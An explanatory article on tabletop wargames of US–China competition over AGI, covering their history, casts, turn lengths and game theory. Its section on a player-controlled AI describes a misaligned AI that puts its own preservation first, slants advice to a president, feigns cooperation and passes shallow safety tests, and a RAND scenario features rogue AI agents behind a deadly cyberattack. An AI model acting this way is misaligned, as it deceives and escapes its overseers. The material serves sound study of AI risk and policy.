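# Tabletop wargames of US–China competition over artificial general intelligence

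## What these games are and why people build them

A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or competition and face the consequences. Armies have trained officers this way for about two centuries, and companies now use wargames to rehearse competing for market share. Since the late 2010s, researchers, think tanks and forecasters have also built wargames about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Players act as the American and Chinese governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI itself, and work through a crisis or a decade of rivalry in a single sitting.

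Most of these games are tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based simulations led by a facilitator, usually with fewer fixed rules than a board game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places them between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players read a prompt, say what they would do and defend it, but their choices usually don't change the story. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. In a tabletop exercise, players' choices change the simulated world, but one person can often run the exercise.

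Play goes in turns, each representing a period of simulated time. In each turn, the facilitator briefs the players on the state of the world, and the players negotiate and decide what to do. Someone then works out what their actions achieved, which wargamers call adjudication. In a debrief after the last turn, the facilitator reveals any remaining secrets, and the players say what surprised them and which results they found hard to believe.

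### From Kriegsspiel to AI futures

Wargaming of this kind began in Prussia. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, date its development there to the late 18th century. The best-known version, Kriegsspiel, came a little later, when a Lieutenant von Reisswitz showed it to the chief of the General Staff in 1824. Umpires worked out each move from charts and tables, and many officers found the rules a burden. Reformers answered with "Free Kriegsspiel", in which the umpire judged the result from experience. An article from the U.S. Army War College recalls the complaint that followed: "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly!" Navies took up the method too. ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), an essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, draws a lesson for AI from the US Navy's games between the world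 wars. Aviators learned in those games that aircraft carriers could fight apart from the battle line, and in 1942 three American carriers ambushed a Japanese fleet at Midway. (American codebreakers deserve a good share of the credit for that ambush.)

In the 1950s the method expanded from simulating battles to simulating government decisions. At RAND, an American policy research organisation, the social scientists Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier ran games in which teams played the great powers in a Cold War crisis. In the 1960s the Pentagon ran crisis games for senior officials, including the Sigma games about Vietnam. RAND later tried to make such exercises more systematic. Its paper *A Design for War Prevention Games* proposed a game about nuclear crises that would use databases to refine hypotheses about policy, and another RAND project replaced some or all of the human teams with computer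 models built on the AI techniques of the day. In the 1990s RAND ran "Day After" exercises on nuclear proliferation and cyber attack, and it now uses the same name for its AGI exercises. AI became a subject of these games much later, and as recently as 2020 Avin and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet used role-play to study AI futures.

### The idea of a race

AGI has no agreed threshold, and the games do not share one. A 2025 RAND newsletter, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. The makers of Intelligence Rising, the oldest of the main games, prefer the term "radically transformative AI", which they define by its effects, as AI that brings change on the scale of farming or the steam engine. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Yet Mazarr, in *Promoting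 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, applies the word to AI that performs thousands of functions as well as humans and some of them dramatically better, which other writers might well call AGI. These differences matter in play because a player who believes that AGI has arrived will act very differently from one who believes that a company is exaggerating.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) describe why states would race to build AGI: they expect the first state to reach it to gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage over its rivals. Nobody knows whether that expectation is correct, but the belief alone can cause a race, or even a war. Mazarr points out that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes gone to war to prevent it. Several of the games let players attempt a preventive attack, which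 is a cyber or military strike meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage.

RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025), another newsletter, explains the trap through the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that RAND researchers developed in the 1950s. Two captured partners in crime must each choose, without speaking to the other, between silence and betrayal. Game theorists describe the problem with four payoffs. For two countries, let T be what a country gets if it races while its rival holds back, R what each gets if both hold back, P what each gets if both race, and S what a country gets if it alone holds back. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma when

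T > R > P > S.

With these payoffs, each side does better by racing, whether its rival races or holds back. So both race, though both would have preferred that neither did.

If racing also carries a danger, such as losing control of the AI, it lowers the racing country's expected payoff by some amount d. When d is larger than T − R, a country does better to hold back if its rival does. Mutual restraint then becomes stable, provided that each side trusts the other to keep to it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, analyzes a series of two-player models and reaches a similar conclusion. Once the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend), conditions for cooperation can appear.

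### Why not just calculate, or forecast?

Wargames can include things that mathematical models have to leave out. In one of RAND's mathematical models, outcomes follow from a single strategic choice, whether or not to accelerate AGI, based on the perceived gains of being first and the perceived risks. This makes strategies easy to compare, but the modeller has to settle the list of moves in advance and treat each country as a single decision-maker. The model cannot show a president discovering that the country's leading AI company has its own plans, or a diplomat proposing a treaty that the modeller had not thought of.

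In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) reviewed methods for forecasting AI's future and found weaknesses in each. Surveys show what experts believe but not why, and the experts may all be wrong in the same direction. Past trends are a limited guide to a technology that is still emerging. Specialists writing from within a single discipline often make good arguments but poor predictions. With nearly all of these methods, the audience only reads or listens, whereas people in a role-play have to make choices and respond to others who have chosen against them. Some experiments suggest that people who act out a conflict predict its course better than people who only think about it.

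None of this makes a game a substitute for the other two. Anyone can rerun an equation with different numbers, and time will show whether a forecast was right. A single game yields one story, and that story depends heavily on who came that day. The case for playing is strongest where the other methods are weakest, and Avin and colleagues tried to say where that is. They took three conditions from Edward Parson, who wrote in the 1990s about what people can learn from games. Parson thought role-play most suitable where the stakes justify a large investment in understanding a decision, but the situation is too complex for standard decision-making procedures. More specifically:

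- Key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several actors. How fast Beijing pushes towards AGI depends on what Washington does, and the reverse.
- The options are ambiguous or poorly known. No government has a tested list of responses to a company that announces AGI.
- Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together, which in this case could mean ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies and AI laboratories.

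The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong supplied two more:

- People expect large changes. Where they expect small ones, a forecaster can extrapolate from current or historical examples and save everybody an afternoon.
- The decision-makers are in conflict. Friction between opponents pushes players towards ideas that none of them would have had alone, including the improbable, high-impact events that ordinary forecasting tends to miss.

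US–China rivalry over AGI seems to meet all five conditions, but this is partly due to the designers' own choices. Someone who sets out to build a game about a race has already decided that the players will be rivals. Avin and colleagues also acknowledge that they sped up their game's timeline, partly to make the setting more dramatic, and that experts disagree about how fast AI will advance. The conditions therefore help in deciding whether a game is worth the effort, but they don't show that its events are likely.

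### Training, exploring, testing

Avin and colleagues advise designers to decide what a game is for before anything else. Its purpose is broadly to train the players, explore possible futures, or test a hypothesis. People often want one game to do all three, but a design that serves one purpose can undermine another.

In the Army War College's *Pacific Strategy* exercise, students plan for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the instructors sometimes adjust the outcome of a move so that students must deal with a particular problem, such as recovering a disabled ship. This is sensible for training because the students need practice with the problem, whether or not the ship would really have broken down. The same adjustment would ruin the result of a game meant to test whether, say, a hotline between the two capitals makes war less likely, because nobody could separate the hotline's effect from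 the instructor's. The tester would instead have to run the same scenario many times, with and without the hotline, and hold everything else as steady as possible.

Exploration, by contrast, calls for giving players more freedom. In the early, unstructured games that Avin and colleagues ran, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they thought of. The games covered secret research programmes, espionage, unemployment, religion and much else. This variety made it hard for the designers to identify patterns across games. Patterns began to appear only after the team fixed the roles and added rules for how AI research worked in the game.

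Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at RAND whose work Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, sorts policy games more finely, into four types. Two are exploratory, used either to draw out how experts picture a problem or to look for new options. A third compares what players decide under different conditions, which is the closest to a hypothesis test. In the fourth, somebody judges the players' actions against a standard. Proper tests are rare in practice. Contributors to War on the Rocks, a national security website, reviewed games that described themselves as analytic and found that most lacked adequate control runs or a proper account of error and bias.

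Most of the AGI games are for training and exploration. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a description of the game from the Cambridge research centre where much of it was developed, lists among its functions making radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to government and corporate policy teams. That function is closer to persuasion than to training or research. It may be a good reason to run a workshop, but it matters when the same workshop is cited as evidence about how a race would go.

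### The main games

**Intelligence Rising** grew out of a three-person role-play in July 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which, according to CSER, "did not end well". Shahar Avin of Cambridge, who took part, then developed it with James Fox, Ross Gruetzemacher and others, and a five-day design workshop in 2019 produced the first structured tabletop version. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has overseen it since 2022. Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 for AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student groups, among others. Sessions usually have 4 to 12 players and last four to five hours. A version of about three hours exists, but Gruetzemacher told Axios, for its article *Seeing the future of AI*, that attempts to shorten the game do not work.

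**The Day After AGI exercises** are two-hour sessions that RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a version in which players confront a sudden crisis, debate it under a simulated National Security Advisor and recommend a course of action to the President. RAND's Rich Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. He counted 52 runs by the autumn of 2025, across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

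**Breakwater**, also from RAND, is much smaller. It needs only two players, one for the United States and one for China.

**The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise** comes from a nonprofit forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group used tabletop exercises while writing its best-known work, *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which competition leads the United States and China to rush towards superintelligence. Players have included AI researchers and policy specialists. A full session can run past six hours, but other organisations have shortened the format. One group of animal advocates played an adapted version in four rounds over three hours.

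## Who plays: governments, companies and the AI itself

The choice of players decides which disagreements a game can show. If one person plays the whole United States, the American president cannot fall out with an American AI company. If everyone plays an American official, nobody can turn down an American offer on Beijing's behalf. The four main games have very different casts:

| Game | Players | China | AI companies | The AI |
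|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakwater | Two people, one per country | One player | No player | No player |
| Intelligence Rising | Four teams | One team | One American team, one Chinese team | No player; dice decide whether it is safe |
| Day After AGI | 10 to 16 people, usually as one US committee | Organisers write its moves | No separate player | Organisers write its moves |
| AI Futures exercise | About a dozen people | Has a player | Leaders and safety staff have players | Has a player |

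### From two players to four teams

Breakwater has two players, one for each country, much like the prisoner's dilemma. An organiser can easily repeat the game with different pairs and compare what they do. The drawback is that a cautious player makes the whole country cautious, because there is no colleague to object.

The designers of Intelligence Rising started from the other end, with almost any role a player could think of. Over some 30 games, most of them free-form, Avin and colleagues tried out diplomats, health officials, robotics firms, weapons makers, advocacy groups and the United Nations, among others. By 2020 they had settled on eight roles:

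- the president and minister of national defence of China
- the president and secretary of defense of the United States
- the chief executive and the head of the AI lab at Alphabet, Google's parent company
- the chief executive and the head of the AI lab at Tencent, a Chinese internet company

Having separate players for companies and states adds decisions that a two-player game has to leave out. A chief executive must weigh risky basic research, which might lead to transformative AI, against products that will earn money sooner. The government must decide whether to pay for the damage those products do. It may also suspect the company of hiding something, which isn't possible when one person plays both.

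When two people play one organisation, they can disagree with each other. Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which people with identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they were acting out. A president and a defence minister might likewise read the same intelligence report and reach different conclusions. Splitting organisations also allows new alliances, such as the coalition that the heads of AI labs formed in some games. Pairing each president with a defence chief means that someone always argues for military concerns, but trade and diplomacy come up only if a player remembers them.

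Later versions of Intelligence Rising have four teams, usually of two or three people each. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2025) defend this small cast by pointing to the early games, in which actors that neither had advanced AI research nor governed it directly had few moves and tended not to change the outcome. The argument is reasonable but partly circular, because a game about building AI will never offer much to actors who don't build it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves think a full-scale wargame with many more actors would be prudent. Taiwan is probably the most conspicuous omission, since nobody played it even though the Chinese team seized its chip factories by force in around a third of the more recent games.

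Players don't always keep the four teams separate. The Chinese government and company teams often spend most of the game around one table, planning their moves together, although the facilitator has introduced them as separate teams and nobody tells them to cooperate. The US government players use the early turns to persuade the companies to cooperate, and US companies act without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies do. Facilitators reinforce this contrast when the US team tries to nationalise a company, as they may require an extra dice check to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge.

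This may accurately reflect the two political systems, or it may equally reflect what the mostly Western players and facilitators believe about China. Giving Tencent its own seat makes a quarrel with Beijing possible in the game, but the players will only start one if they think it could happen.

Even so, there is a good case for giving companies their own players. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that governments in a simulated crisis had to rely on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. A company player has to decide what to share, and can decide badly. Without one, the organisers set in advance how much the company will share, and the government players never find out what would have made the company share more.

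### What a role sheet contains

Few players already know how to play the head of Tencent's AI lab, so for the 2020 game Avin and colleagues wrote a sheet for each organisation and another for each character. A role sheet generally has to cover the role's goals, powers and limits. Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a short briefing for players, covers all three.

Each team has four kinds of power. It can use hard power for military action, soft power to shape opinion, attract talent and influence laws, and cyber power to hack other teams or defend itself. The fourth power, its budget, buys talent and strengthens the other three. Each round, a team gets two actions, at least one of which must be public, and must assign all its AI researchers to projects. A team can win by gaining a lasting lead in any of the four powers or by developing transformative AI safely.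 Everyone loses if the world becomes too unstable, or if anyone develops transformative AI without enough safety work.

The briefing lists the same routes to victory for all four teams, so China and Alphabet can differ only in their powers, their individual sheets and how people portray them. The briefing also encourages players to "embody the character", which can conflict with trying to win. For example, a player with four hours to play may well try a clever move that a real chief executive might pass up because the board would never approve it.

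Avin and colleagues handled this tension with a rule of thumb. Players should try to bring about the world their character wants, within realistic constraints but without being too conservative. About one action in ten should be something the player thinks the real person would have only a 10% chance of doing. Real leaders sometimes surprise people, and a game in which everyone always takes the most likely option would miss that.

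A role sheet can't replace knowledge of the role. In the 2020 game, many players knew roughly what a US president cares about and can do, but knew much less about technology executives or the heads of AI labs. In some of the earlier free-form games, the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to work out the role. In others, players did their own reading. Both probably help, but they take time that busy officials may not have.

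### One cabinet and a scripted China

RAND's Day After AGI exercises avoid most of these problems by putting everyone on the same side. The players usually form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who consider security questions for the President. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In some sessions, players don't take on fictional posts and draw on their own experience instead. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) asks for "light roleplay", in which players represent the interests and responsibilities of a post but don't have to stick to these or imitate anyone who has held it. The players' fictional staffs supply the options. Nobody plays the President, so a session ends in a recommendation, and the players never learn whether the President would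 have accepted it.

Nobody plays China either, so it appears only in the organisers' script and the players' guesses. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the US government can't tell who launched it. Players in all four runs argued about who was responsible. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. It would be very hard to do both. If the game had included a Chinese team, players could have asked Beijing about the attack, and the Chinese players could have denied responsibility, offered evidence or taken offence.

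The format has advantages. Each group faces nearly the same crisis, so the organisers can compare sessions. Players need no preparation, and Americans play Americans. Two of the four Robot Insurgency groups included current or former senior officials in roles they knew first-hand. But the mix of players varied a lot. Current or former government officials and staff filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. All 11 players in one run came from government, compared with only one of the 12 in another. The "cabinet" in these exercises can therefore consist mostly of analysts imagining what officials would do.

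Predd and colleagues used a similar format for Two Moonshots, another of RAND's scenarios. *Responding to the Unknown* describes a similar exercise run by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Players took the parts of US departments and agencies, among others, while the script raised the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Such exercises are good at showing what American officials would want to know and which plans they lack, but they can't show whether an American response would calm Beijing or provoke it, because the organisers write Beijing's next move in advance.

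### A seat for the AI

The AI Futures Project's exercise has the most varied cast of the four. For a session in Montréal, Omega Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* lists roles for the US government, the leaders of a top AI company, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The facilitator plays the rest of the world under the name "Reality". The cast varies between sessions. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes sitting opposite a US President and a chief of staff, next to a man playing the entire AI safety community. Another session had a role for Europe.

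With more roles, pressure can come from more directions. A safety team can warn its own bosses, the public can turn against a company, and an ally can refuse to back a treaty. But each role also becomes very coarse, and one person can hardly represent a divided public. The Montréal cast is also uneven, with a government, a company's leaders and a safety team on the American side and only one role for China. Its players can act out an argument between an American lab and the White House, but a single player would have to imagine both sides of a similar argument in China.

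The most unusual role is the AI. Its goals come from a random draw that can produce aligned goals, misaligned goals or a mixture of the two. Adler, playing the AI, rolled dice and got a mixture. The character wasn't evil, but it would put its own preservation ahead of doing what was right for humanity if it had to choose. It became more capable with each round, including at training even more powerful AIs.

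Some games treat AI as a technology that the players build. In Intelligence Rising, teams advance along a technology tree, and if one of them deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll at the end of the game decides whether it is safe. If a person plays the AI instead, a misaligned AI can pursue a strategy over several turns. It can cooperate for as long as that is useful, slant its advice to a president, or exploit a dispute between humans. It can also behave well enough to pass safety tests that check only for flagrant misbehaviour.

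In one session, the AI had mixed goals. It wanted power, but only within certain ethical limits, and it also wanted to follow its developer's published rules of conduct. Those rules gave weight to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives to an AI. When a power struggle broke out inside the company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt. A technology track that records only whether an AI is safe would not have shown this.

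Because the AI's alignment is drawn at random, an AI that seems helpful might really be helpful. If it were misaligned in every session, experienced players would distrust it from the start and learn very little about the harder problem of deciding whether to trust it. But if the AI turns out to be hostile in half of all sessions, that mostly reflects the odds the designers chose and is no evidence that half of all real AIs would be hostile.

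These games are limited because a human has to play an AI far cleverer than any human. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably have come up with better plans. If so, the game was too easy on humanity. It may also have been too hard, because the players have to grant the AI abilities that nobody has seen yet. One participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises.

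It is also unclear how many AIs a game should include. Much of what an AI tries to do comes from its system prompt, so copies of the same model could have thousands or even millions of different goals, too many for each to have its own player. The argument for including only a few is that computing power is very unevenly distributed. In one session, the five largest groups of AIs, each with its own goals, controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The players could therefore treat the world as having between one and four main AI factions, plus many minor ones that could cause trouble or raise the alarm. This simplification seems sensible while a few companies own most of the computers, but it would probably stop working if powerful AI spread widely.

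### Who can play China?

Playing a foreign government may be almost as hard as playing an AI, and the difficulty is easier to overlook because players can sound fluent and still be wrong. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that their players, mostly from the United States and Europe, were much more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones. They also doubted that players' confidence meant accuracy. Even American players struggled when an election in the game meant switching from a president of one party to a president of the other, so their portrayal of the Chinese leadership deserves some suspicion.

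None of the 43 games took place in China. Twenty-one were held in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and eight fully online. This matters because players acting as the Chinese government tended to make AI safety a priority. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to do so, so one would expect them to portray a China worried about misaligned AI, whatever the Chinese government actually thinks.

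Differences in players' experience can also make a game's results misleading. In one game, the person playing China had played before, while others were still learning the rules. This player put large resources into secret moves from the start. An observer who didn't know about the player's experience could easily have thought this choice reflected a theory of Chinese strategy.

Wargames without Chinese participants may miss how a Chinese team would interpret American moves. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door exercise from the 2010s that did include Chinese participants, which the US military funded and he helped to organise. It concerned a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, not AI. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the disputed area, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team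 was deeply alarmed because it believed the new position was ideal for launching combat operations and made the carrier harder to attack.

If Americans had played both sides, the China team might well have taken the carrier's departure as the friendly gesture it was meant to be, and the players would have concluded that the gesture worked. A similar misreading could happen with AGI if Washington moved a company's most powerful AI into a guarded government facility to stop criminals from stealing it, and Beijing saw the move as the start of a weapons programme. The evidence from the wargame is a brief recollection of a single episode, in an essay that argues for a less competitive policy towards China. It shows that real teams can misread each other in this way, but not how often they do.

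The most direct remedy is to invite Chinese participants, but those who can attend are rarely the ones who would make the decisions. A Chinese academic may not know how the leadership would react to an American AGI, and may not want to guess in front of Americans. American officials would have similar inhibitions. A Day After group would be unlikely to talk frankly about pre-empting Chinese military action with Chinese guests present. Swaine's exercise also belonged to a long-term project, whereas Intelligence Rising has found most of its groups by word of mouth.

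Specialists on China are easier to recruit. They can play the Chinese leadership or advise the person who does, and they should at least catch the most basic mistakes. But no government has ever had to respond to AGI, so even an excellent specialist is extrapolating. The other players may also defer to the specialist and treat one scholar's theory of Beijing as fact.

Organisers can also run the same game with different versions of a role. The AI Futures exercise has a variant called "Optimal China", in which the Chinese leadership is competent, very worried about AI, and unwilling to accept either a risk of human extinction or American dominance in AI. A similar variant gives the United States an unusually competent and worried government. Comparing such sessions could show how much a result depends on the character of one government, but not which version of that government is right. The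 result also depends on how the player carries out the role. After one Optimal China session, an organiser thought China could have played much more aggressively, so it is unclear whether the difficulty came from China's position or from the player.

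## How turns work and how much time each one covers

Players in a turn-based game make decisions only at certain points and learn afterward what happened in between. The length of a turn therefore determines which events they can influence.

### One turn, step by step

In the 2020 game by Avin and colleagues, the facilitator begins each turn with a "world update". In the final update of one early game, set in 2035, unemployment was 17.1%, there was a Chinese city of 10,000 people on Mars, and somebody had built AGI. Sources were between 25% and 75% confident that the AGI was safe. Without these updates, players would act on different guesses about the state of the world and would probably spend much of the turn comparing them.

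Next, the players negotiate. They can offer a treaty, threaten sanctions or try to hire each other's researchers. This phase takes a lot of time, so organisers in a hurry may want to cut it, but without it the players are in much the same position as the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, who can't talk to each other.

Each team then chooses its private actions, such as espionage or a secret research project. These let a team break a treaty without being caught at once, so its rivals have to decide whether to trust its promises. Public actions, such as new laws, product launches and military deployments, come afterwards. They let a team commit itself in front of everyone, which is more convincing than a promise made during the negotiations. Because teams choose their private actions first, they can't adapt them to what a rival has just announced.

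The facilitator then resolves the actions, sometimes with a random number generator, and uses dice for research projects. The facilitator reports some results privately to the team concerned and holds others until the next world update, when players often learn that an action did more than they intended. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris in which the US team blocked all chip exports to China. About an hour into the game, the moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

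Intelligence Rising limits each team to two actions per turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that this makes attention scarce, since a US team that uses both actions on China has none left for its own companies. But because each turn covers two years, the US government can make only one major decision a year, which seems too few.

### From hours to years

The games differ widely in how much time a turn represents. At the short end, *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a game about a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, whose five turns covered about 24 hours. The game did not involve AGI, but it shows how closely a game can follow a crisis.

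| Game | Simulated time | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
| Svalbard crisis | Five turns over about 24 hours | Not stated |
| Day After AGI | Two turns, about a week apart in the Robot Insurgency scenario | Two hours |
| AI Futures exercise | One to three months per turn | Usually about 30 minutes per turn |
| 2020 role-play | Four to eight turns of one or two years each | Not stated |
| Intelligence Rising, later version | Two years per turn, 10 to 14 years in total | About four hours |

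RAND sets its Day After AGI exercises only 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the script says otherwise, players can assume that technology and world politics are much as they are today, so Smith and colleagues don't have to describe a decade of imagined changes. The exercises have two turns, and the second mainly changes the problem. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, players learn in the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents launched the cyberattack, and the facilitator then asks them to reassess their earlier advice. Shamir and colleagues also used two turns for exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

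Turn length varies in the AI Futures exercise. In Montréal, a turn takes about 30 minutes and represents one to three months, according to Omega Labs. Adler also played 30-minute rounds, each covering "a few months". A Munich group planned a faster version, with ten minutes for each month, according to Meetup's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*. A simulated month therefore takes 10 to 30 minutes to play in these two cities, compared with at most two minutes in Intelligence Rising, based on CSER's figures.

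The AI Futures exercise can include this much detail because it starts late. The standard version from the AI Futures Project begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The project considers this the last point at which its scenario is close to a robust prediction, and expects governments to consider extreme measures only afterwards. But a late start can leave too little time for some strategies. The session with an unusually competent China began about nine months before superintelligence, and one player thought this gave China little time to act.

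The start date also becomes outdated quickly. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved in about three months from late 2029 to mid 2028. Organisers can keep the same opening situation and change the year, as the Montréal group did by setting its start in January 2028.

A game can also skip ahead in time. *Utopia or Oblivion?*, a report by Gartenstein-Ross and Urban for the US Irregular Warfare Center, describes a 2021 game about climate change, new weapons and changing ideas of sovereignty. It began in 2026 and jumped to 2036 halfway through, so that players had to live with the long-term results of their decisions. This is a good way to discourage short-term thinking, but players can't act during the skipped decade, which in a game about AGI could easily include the whole race.

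### When progress speeds up

A fixed turn length works best when roughly the same amount happens in each turn. AI progress may not be that steady, because once AI systems can do AI research, they may help build better systems, which then do the research even faster.

Suppose AI takes over nearly all AI research in March and superintelligence follows in September. In a game with one-year turns, where players make decisions each January, the whole transition happens within one turn. The facilitator announces it as news, and players have no chance to pause the research, attack a rival's data centres or propose a treaty while it is happening.

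If the transition began in October instead, players would get one decision, in January, halfway through it. In general, if a transition lasts D months, each turn lasts L months and the starting month is random, players get an average of D/L decisions during the transition. For a six-month transition, the average is half a decision with one-year turns and a quarter with two-year turns, so players with two-year turns would get no decisions during the transition three times out of four.

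Intelligence Rising partly avoids this because a team has to finish one technology before it can attempt the next, so players can usually make decisions in between. But this also limits how fast AI can advance, and with two-year turns the limit is quite low. A simulation written for a retreat of Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, has the opposite problem. Its six rounds cover about six months each, but its background story includes AI systems that make a year's progress every week. At that rate, a single round would contain 26 years of progress.

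One solution is to shorten the turns as AI speeds up. Take a game that covers four years, with the transition in the last six months, and allow 30 minutes for each turn:

| Length of turns | Number of turns | Playing time | Decisions in the last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months throughout | 4 | 2 hours | 0 |
| 6 months throughout | 8 | 4 hours | 1 |
| 1 month throughout | 48 | 24 hours | 6 |
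| Two turns each of 12, 6 and 3 months, then six of 1 month | 12 | 6 hours | 6 |

The shrinking turns give players as many decisions during the transition as monthly turns would, in a quarter of the playing time. The Army War College's *Pacific Strategy* exercise also shortens its turns. According to War Room's *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, the first day covers a six-month crisis, the second has two turns of a month each, and the third has two turns that cover 72 hours of fighting.

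If the facilitator announces mid-game that the next turn will cover one month instead of six, players will guess that something important is about to happen. The organisers can avoid giving this away by publishing the schedule in advance, but then AI progress in the game has to speed up when the schedule calls for shorter turns.

Designers who shorten turns have to adjust what a team can do in each one. If each team still gets two actions when turns shrink from 12 months to one, a government goes from two actions a year to 24, just when the game is supposed to show AI outpacing governments. A better rule would give each action its own duration, so that a law that takes six months to pass takes six monthly turns. Someone then has to keep track of unfinished laws and half-built data centres, and in a small game this is usually the facilitator, who is already busy.

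### Who moves first

Players can move one after another or all at once. In the first tabletop version of Intelligence Rising, all teams commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves them together. Each round of the Contrary Research simulation also ends with simultaneous secret actions, after open talks and private deals.

Turn order matters most when players can attack. Suppose that the United States and China each have a 60% chance of crippling the other's data centres, and that a crippled country can't strike back. If both want to attack and the United States moves first, it succeeds 60% of the time. China responds in the other 40% of cases and succeeds in 60% of those, or 24% overall. The country that moves first is therefore two and a half times as likely to win, despite having the same odds per attack.

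If the two countries attack simultaneously, each has a 24% chance of being the only survivor. There is a 36% chance that both are crippled and a 16% chance that neither is. Neither country gains from moving first or second, and each has to consider that they might destroy each other. With alternating moves, even a peaceful player may attack now because the rival moves next. An observer could mistake that for a finding about US–China relations when it is a result of the turn order.

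Simultaneous moves are fairer, but they make it harder to react. If American intelligence sees China preparing an attack, the US team may have to wait until the next turn to protect its data centres. Long turns make this worse, since two "simultaneous" attacks in a two-year turn could be 18 months apart, and the facilitator has to decide which came first. Designers could add a short phase for emergency responses, which would add a few minutes to each turn.

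Small differences in timing can matter. In one online game of Intelligence Rising, the US team had already used both of its actions when the Alphabet player openly began research towards AGI despite an international agreement against it. China attacked the company, but one US player, who had about two minutes to respond, only later thought of asking the facilitator whether the US could send in the army.

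### Why the last turn is different

Knowing when the game will end can also change how people play. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, suppose a country gets T = 5 points for racing while its rival holds back, R = 3 if both hold back, P = 1 if both race, and S = 0 for holding back alone. The United States and China play five turns, add up their points, and know that the fifth turn is the last.

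In turn five, there are no later turns to consider, so each country does better by racing. In turn four, both know that they will race in turn five whatever happens. Holding back can't earn them later cooperation, so they race in turn four too. The same reasoning applies to turns three, two and one. This reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, predicts that the two countries will race from the start and finish with 5 points each, when they could have had 15.

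Real players seldom reason that far back, and are more likely to cooperate for a while and then break the agreement near the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have seen a similar pattern in Intelligence Rising. Negotiations late in the game usually fail to produce terms that satisfy both governments, and hurried agreements often collapse into cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. Several teams often develop the most advanced AI on the final turn. The approaching end of the game may not be the only reason, because the most powerful technologies come at the end of the technology tree, when the temptation to break an agreement would be strongest anyway. But players, unlike real governments, don't have to deal with each other after the last turn.

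A random ending makes it riskier to break an agreement. After each turn, the facilitator could roll a die and stop the game on a one, so that the probability of another turn, q, is always 5/6. Suppose that each country holds back until the other races, and then races for the rest of the game. If both keep holding back, each can expect R/(1 − q) points. A country that breaks the agreement gets T once and P in every later turn, or T + qP/(1 − q) in total. Holding back is at least as good when

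q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers above, q has to be at least 1/2, so the die makes cooperation possible. But if racing alone is worth 20 points instead of 5, q has to be at least 17/19, or about 89%, so the die is no longer enough. A country that gets superintelligence first might even be immune to retaliation, in which case the prospect of more turns wouldn't deter it.

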